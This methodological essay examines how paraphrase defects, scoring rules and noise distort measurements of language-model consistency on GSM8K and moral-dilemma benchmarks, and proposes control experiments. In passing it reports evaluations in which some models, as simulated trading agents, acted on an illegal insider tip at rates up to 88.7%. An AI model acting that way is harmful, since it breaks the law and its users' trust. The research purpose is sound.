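Five people compared about 1,250 pairs and said whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the program on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, which contain factual questions, and on 94.6% from MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, on the school maths problems in GSM8K. If all the pairs had already passed the three automatic checks, as the paper implies, about 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases were still defective by the annotators' standard.

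GSM8K is also the collection most like a set of moral vignettes, because its problems are short stories about people and contain several facts that a paraphraser has to keep. Unlike moral vignettes, they have an answer key, so a changed number has a definite effect. Srikanth and colleagues also had to reject more human paraphrases of problems about social conduct than of other problems.

The researchers then made the filter stricter by requiring a second LLM judge, GPT-5, to accept each paraphrase too. With a second judge, agreement with the human annotators on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The researchers compared the *mismatch rate* under both filters. This is the share of questions where a model's result on the original wording (right or wrong) differs from its most common result across all the wordings. They tested 15 models this way, including these:

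| Model | Mismatch with one judge | Mismatch with GPT-5 as second judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.12% | 2.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.64% | 9.51% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 22.53% |

The researchers conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. This holds for their general claim because the weaker models stayed about as unstable as before and even the best models still changed some answers. But the stricter filter removed about a third of GPT-4.1's mismatches and half of GPT-4.1-mini's.

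The same pattern appears across the whole group. The six models that started below 5% fell from 3.5% to 2.6% on average, a drop of about a quarter. The seven that started above 10% hardly changed, from 15.3% to 15.0%. Rearranging the correction formula shows why:

*F* = *f* + *d* × (*g* − *f*)

A consistent model rarely changes its answer on a sound paraphrase, so defects cause nearly all of its changes on defective ones. An erratic model would have changed its answer on many of the defective paraphrases anyway. Defects therefore account for a larger share of measured inconsistency as models become more consistent, and a paraphrase set with few enough defects for testing GPT-3.5 may have too many for testing its successors.

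These results call for caution, partly because the counts are small. GSM8K supplied 989 questions, so GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from about 26 questions to about 13. The average number of paraphrases per question also fell, from 8.44 to 7.30, which can change the majority result even if the discarded paraphrases were sound. A strict judge may also be more likely to accept rewrites that stay close to the original, which would make any model look more consistent.

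A different second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, left only 4.37 paraphrases per question. GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell only to 2.18% and GPT-4.1's to 2.67%, so discarding more paraphrases didn't necessarily remove more mismatches. Another useful test would be to discard paraphrases at random until as many remained as after the strict filter. If the mismatch rate stayed at its original level, the improvement would have to come from which paraphrases the judge removed.

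The size of the filter's effect is also surprising, because the mismatch rate depends on a majority. If 7.6% of paraphrases were defective and the defects were independent, the chance that at least five of a question's eight paraphrases were defective would be about 0.01%. With fewer defects, the majority could change only if the model was already divided. The defects may instead have clustered on a few questions that GPT-4.1-mini kept misreading in the same way.

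Average accuracy is more sensitive to scattered bad paraphrases. On GSM8K, the 13 models in the main comparison were 3.3 to 6.4 points less accurate across the wordings than on the original questions. If 7.6% of paraphrases had a different correct answer from the original, a model that solved 94% of the originals would lose up to about 7 points for that reason alone, so bad paraphrases could explain the entire loss.

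Another explanation is that the original questions were in the models' training data. The researchers argue that memorization can't fully explain the results, because models also solved paraphrases of some questions they had failed in the original wording. Marking the defective GSM8K paraphrases and recalculating accuracy without them would help settle the question.

### Two points or ninety-nine?

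No study of moral dilemmas seems to have run a similar test, and published results on moral paraphrases differ widely. Libert and colleagues found the largest swing, 99 points in one simulated job. The result at the other extreme comes from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), in which models played repeated business games where the ethical choice costs money.

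Backmann and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of the instructions for each of two games, then tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one game, the heads of two rival AI companies decide every month whether to train on private user data, which attracts more customers. In the other, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly and share them, but each month either can report less than they earned. The morality score measures how often, or how fully, a model takes the ethical option. Scores on the paraphrases differed from scores on the original instructions by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

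| | Libert and colleagues | *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | Backmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | act in a simulated job | judge a short case | play a repeated business game |
| Models | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Wordings compared | five of each scenario | two of each case | the original and three paraphrases |
| Size of the test | 3 scenarios, each at 5 levels of seriousness | 10 cases | 2 game setups |
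| Result | largest shift for each model: 46 to 99 points | same verdict on 90% to 100% of pairs | average difference of 1.8 points |
| Reported check of the rewrites | none | none | none |

These results are less contradictory than they look. A model that always gives the same answer to a particular wording can only score 0% or 100% on it, so if its answer changes between two wordings, the difference is 100 points. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, four of the five models gave different verdicts on one pair, either with reasoning on or with it off (or at its minimum). The largest difference for each of those models would probably be close to 100 points, even though their average consistency would be at least 90%.

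That study lists the idea that paraphrases cause frequent flips as "rejected", but ten pairs are too few to support that conclusion. A model that passed all ten could still have a true flip rate of up to about 26%.

Measured inconsistency also depends on how strongly the models favour one verdict. All five models in the same study agreed on 79 of its 100 scenarios, many of them versions of well-known cases from moral philosophy. A model that strongly favours a verdict, or has memorised it, will probably repeat it when the wording changes.

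In the business games, both models reported all their earnings in the original version of the contract game. In the original data game, DeepSeek-R1 respected users' privacy in only 1.7% of rounds and GPT-4o did so in 75%, so only GPT-4o's rate in the data game could have moved far in either direction. If the other nine of the twelve comparisons had shown no change, an average change of 1.8 points would mean that this rate shifted by about 7 points per paraphrase. A shift of that size could be chance, because GPT-4o's results in the data game also varied considerably between runs of the same text.

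Libert and colleagues instead designed their scenarios so that either choice would be defensible. In one, a support agent for a smart-home company can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises over five levels from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, averaged over the paraphrases.

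Claude's answer must change somewhere in between. If one wording makes the price sound slightly higher, the change could come one level earlier, and the two wordings would then give very different rates at that level but similar rates at most of the others. This could explain Claude's 99-point spread, though the spread may have come from the chemical leak scenario instead. A model that is sensitive to wording only near its threshold is still inconsistent, but much less so than one whose answers could vary at any price.

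### What a noise correction leaves in

To allow for chance, Libert and colleagues first calculate the variance of the five wordings' rates at each level of seriousness, *s*². With 100 runs per wording, some of this variance is random. They estimate the random part from the average rate, *p̄*, and subtract it:

variance due to wording = *s*² − *p̄* × (1 − *p̄*) / 100

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Their stability score is then

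*S* = 1 − √(average variance due to wording / 0.30)

The average is over the five levels. The largest variance that five rates can have is 0.30, when two are at one extreme and three at the other. A score of 1 means the wording made no difference beyond chance.

Now suppose, using invented rates, that four wordings are sound and produce the action 10%, 15%, 20% and 10% of the time, while a fifth has drifted from the original meaning and produces it 95% of the time. The variance is 0.134, and the correction removes only 0.002 of that as noise. If every level had these rates, the stability score would be 0.34. Without the drifted wording, the score would be 0.94, and the spread would fall from 85 points to 10.

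The correction can't remove drift because drift isn't random. The defective text is the same in all 100 runs, so it shifts the model's answers in the same direction each time. Even 10,000 runs would only give a more precise estimate of that shift.

Drift would also affect the score for *decisiveness*, which is low when a model's average rate is close to 50%. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 in a scenario about a financial company's data policies. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt produces opposite choices about half the time, but they average over the five wordings first. A model that always acts on two wordings and never on the other three averages 40% and has a decisiveness of only 0.04, even though its choice on each wording never changes.

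The paper and its appendices report no human ratings, entailment tests or other checks of the rewrites. The ambiguous cases come to 75 texts (three scenarios, each with five levels and five wordings per level), which two people could reasonably check against a feature sheet.

Results for individual wordings would also help, because all nine models received the same rewrites. If nearly every model shifted in the same direction on the third wording, the first step would be to reread it. If each model shifted on a different wording, a defect in the texts would be a less likely explanation. Neither pattern would be proof, since models trained on similar material may share the same weaknesses.

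None of this shows that the rewrites were bad. A small change of tone would not normally justify a swing from almost never to almost always, so a paraphrase would have to change something more important. Several models were also almost perfectly stable in the chemical leak scenario. The result is good evidence that some pairs of texts lead models to opposite choices, but weaker evidence that those pairs posed the same dilemma.

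### What a new company name can change

The best evidence that the models themselves are unstable comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix, because one of its changes leaves little room for drift. Libert and colleagues took a published scenario in which an AI trading agent receives an illegal tip, and changed one kind of detail at a time, such as the company's name, the agent's name, the manager's name, the formatting or the wording. They ran each version 300 times on seven models.

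Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not trade on the tip in any version. Libert and colleagues point out that these models may have robust principles or may simply recognise a famous test. The other four models reacted to most of the changes. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of insider trading ranged from 0% to 88.7% across the versions, and every kind of change affected it significantly, including a new company name.

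Renaming an invented company doesn't alter the tip, the law or the agent's instructions. If the choice still changes beyond the noise floor, the inconsistency almost certainly comes from the model, and the researcher doesn't need a panel of raters to confirm that. Some names do carry associations, though: "Viper Capital" sounds less scrupulous than "Meadow Savings", and a real company's name brings its reputation with it. The cleanest test would use several equally bland names.

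Changing the company name had a moderate effect on the four models that sometimes broke the law, with a Cramér's V between 0.20 and 0.25 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Changing the wording and sentence structure had a much stronger effect, above 0.53. Libert and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with the amount of text changed. That may be true, but changing more text also creates more chances to alter the meaning, so the stronger effect could come from either the amount of text changed or a change in meaning.

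They also describe full rewrites as giving an upper bound on the effect of surface changes, which is fair if it means that the true effect could be smaller. The company name helps to set a lower bound, since some of these models respond to details irrelevant to the decision. That lower bound can't be applied to other models or dilemmas without repeating the test.

### When the scoring is at fault

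False flips can come from scoring as well as from bad paraphrases. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions with answer keys. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions with GPT-4o's help and kept the questions the same.

For multiple-choice questions, a common scoring method ignores what the model writes and picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the instructions. Since most such questions have four options, 25% is about what guessing would achieve. The standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash read Gemma's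 written answers and marked them instead, it fell to about half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which can't be right with so small a standard deviation.)

The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between their rankings under different instructions rising from 0.30 to 0.92 on the same science questions. The researchers scored one set of mathematics problems with a program that recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer, and its results were about as stable as the LLM judge's. The problem is therefore bad scoring rules rather than automatic scoring in general.

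Hua and colleagues found that better scoring made average accuracy stable across versions of the instructions, but individual answers still changed between right and wrong. A moral consistency test measures these changes in individual answers. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 versions, and only 73% of the questions had the same mark throughout. For the hardest science questions, the figure was 52%. These results support a narrower claim than Hua and colleagues' conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

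The size of the problem is easy to estimate for a yes-or-no verdict. If the scorer mislabels each reply with probability *e*, independently of the others, two identical verdicts will look different with probability

2 × *e* × (1 − *e*)

A scorer that is right 97% of the time would therefore create a false flip in about 5.8% of pairs, which is nearly as large as the corrected flip rate of 6.5% in the first example. Researchers could easily miss this problem because 97% accuracy sounds excellent.

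Scoring errors probably don't explain why the three moral studies disagree, since all three specified a machine-readable answer format. The business games used a number after the word "Answer", and *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* used a form with a separate field for the verdict. Only 37 of that study's 3,000 requests failed or returned unreadable output.

Paraphrasing can distort the results a little more easily in the simulated jobs. In the chemical leak scenario, the program counts the model as intervening only if its next reply contains the intervention code. A paraphrase that made the model ask the engineer one more question first would lower the measured intervention rate, even if the model entered the code in its following message.

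### Controls that separate the causes

The easiest control is to run the identical text several times, with the same settings and scorer, and mix these repeats with the paraphrases. The flips between repeats give *n*, the noise floor, which includes the scorer's random mistakes. This noise can be small. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, each model judged each of 100 cases three times in each mode, and the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of them.

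Tests need to be repeated even at the least random setting. In the insider trading scenario, Libert and colleagues repeated the same test of 300 runs six times and got rates that differed by 3 to 10 points. Lowering the temperature did not reduce these differences.

Repeating the same prompt does not reveal scoring errors that depend on the wording. A more formal paraphrase might lead the model to reply "Maya has a professional obligation to disclose the incident", which a program searching for "yes" would fail to count. The researcher should therefore read the model's replies as well as the paraphrases for a sample of flips.

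A second kind of control uses texts that the researcher has altered on purpose. Libert and colleagues wrote some versions that raise the stakes and others in which everyone involved wants the same outcome and the rules allow it. For example, the manager of the chemical site gives permission to intervene. GPT-5.4 always made the agreed choice in the resolved versions of the financial scenario, though its choices in the ambiguous versions were unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, disclosed the policy details almost every time in the ambiguous versions, and sometimes still did so after the legal team had warned it that the internal documents contained errors.

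Controls like these guard against rewarding a model for ignoring the facts. They are less useful for estimating *g*, because accidental drift usually changes a vignette much less than a manager's permission does. To estimate *g*, the researcher should plant defects that paraphrasers really produce. In the vignette about the nurse who sees a colleague take painkillers, one version might drop "probably" from "will probably lose his job", and another might replace "two painkiller tablets" with "drugs". The flip rate on such versions, weighted by how common each defect is in the real set, is a reasonable estimate of *g*.

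It is also useful to change details that should not affect the verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* presents ten cases in three versions each, which differ in a detail such as a person's race, religion or occupation. With the reasoning mode off or at its minimum, the verdict changed in one to three of the ten cases, depending on the model. As with company names, the rest of the text can stay the same, so its meaning is less likely to change by accident. But the details need to be chosen carefully, because some of those the study varies, such as age and criminal history, could reasonably affect some verdicts.

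The researcher can also avoid the need for *g* by rereading the flips. If a share *s* of the flipped pairs turn out to contain drift, then

*f* = *F* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*)

In the first example, 40% of the flips came from defective paraphrases, so this gives 0.10 × 0.60 / 0.92 ≈ 6.5%, as before. The researcher still needs an ordinary random sample to estimate *d*. The readers must not know which pairs flipped, because a reader who knows the verdict changed will look harder for a defect and is likely to find one.

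Finally, people can judge the same set as the model, a check that none of the three moral studies included. It is most informative to compare their shifts on each paraphrase. Suppose a rewrite of the nurse vignette raises a model's rate of advising Maya to report Tom by 60 points. If the same rewrite shifts people's rate by 2 points, the model is probably reacting to something that most readers consider unimportant. If it shifts people's rate by 40 points, the rewrite may have changed the case, or people may be showing a framing effect that the model learned from human writing.
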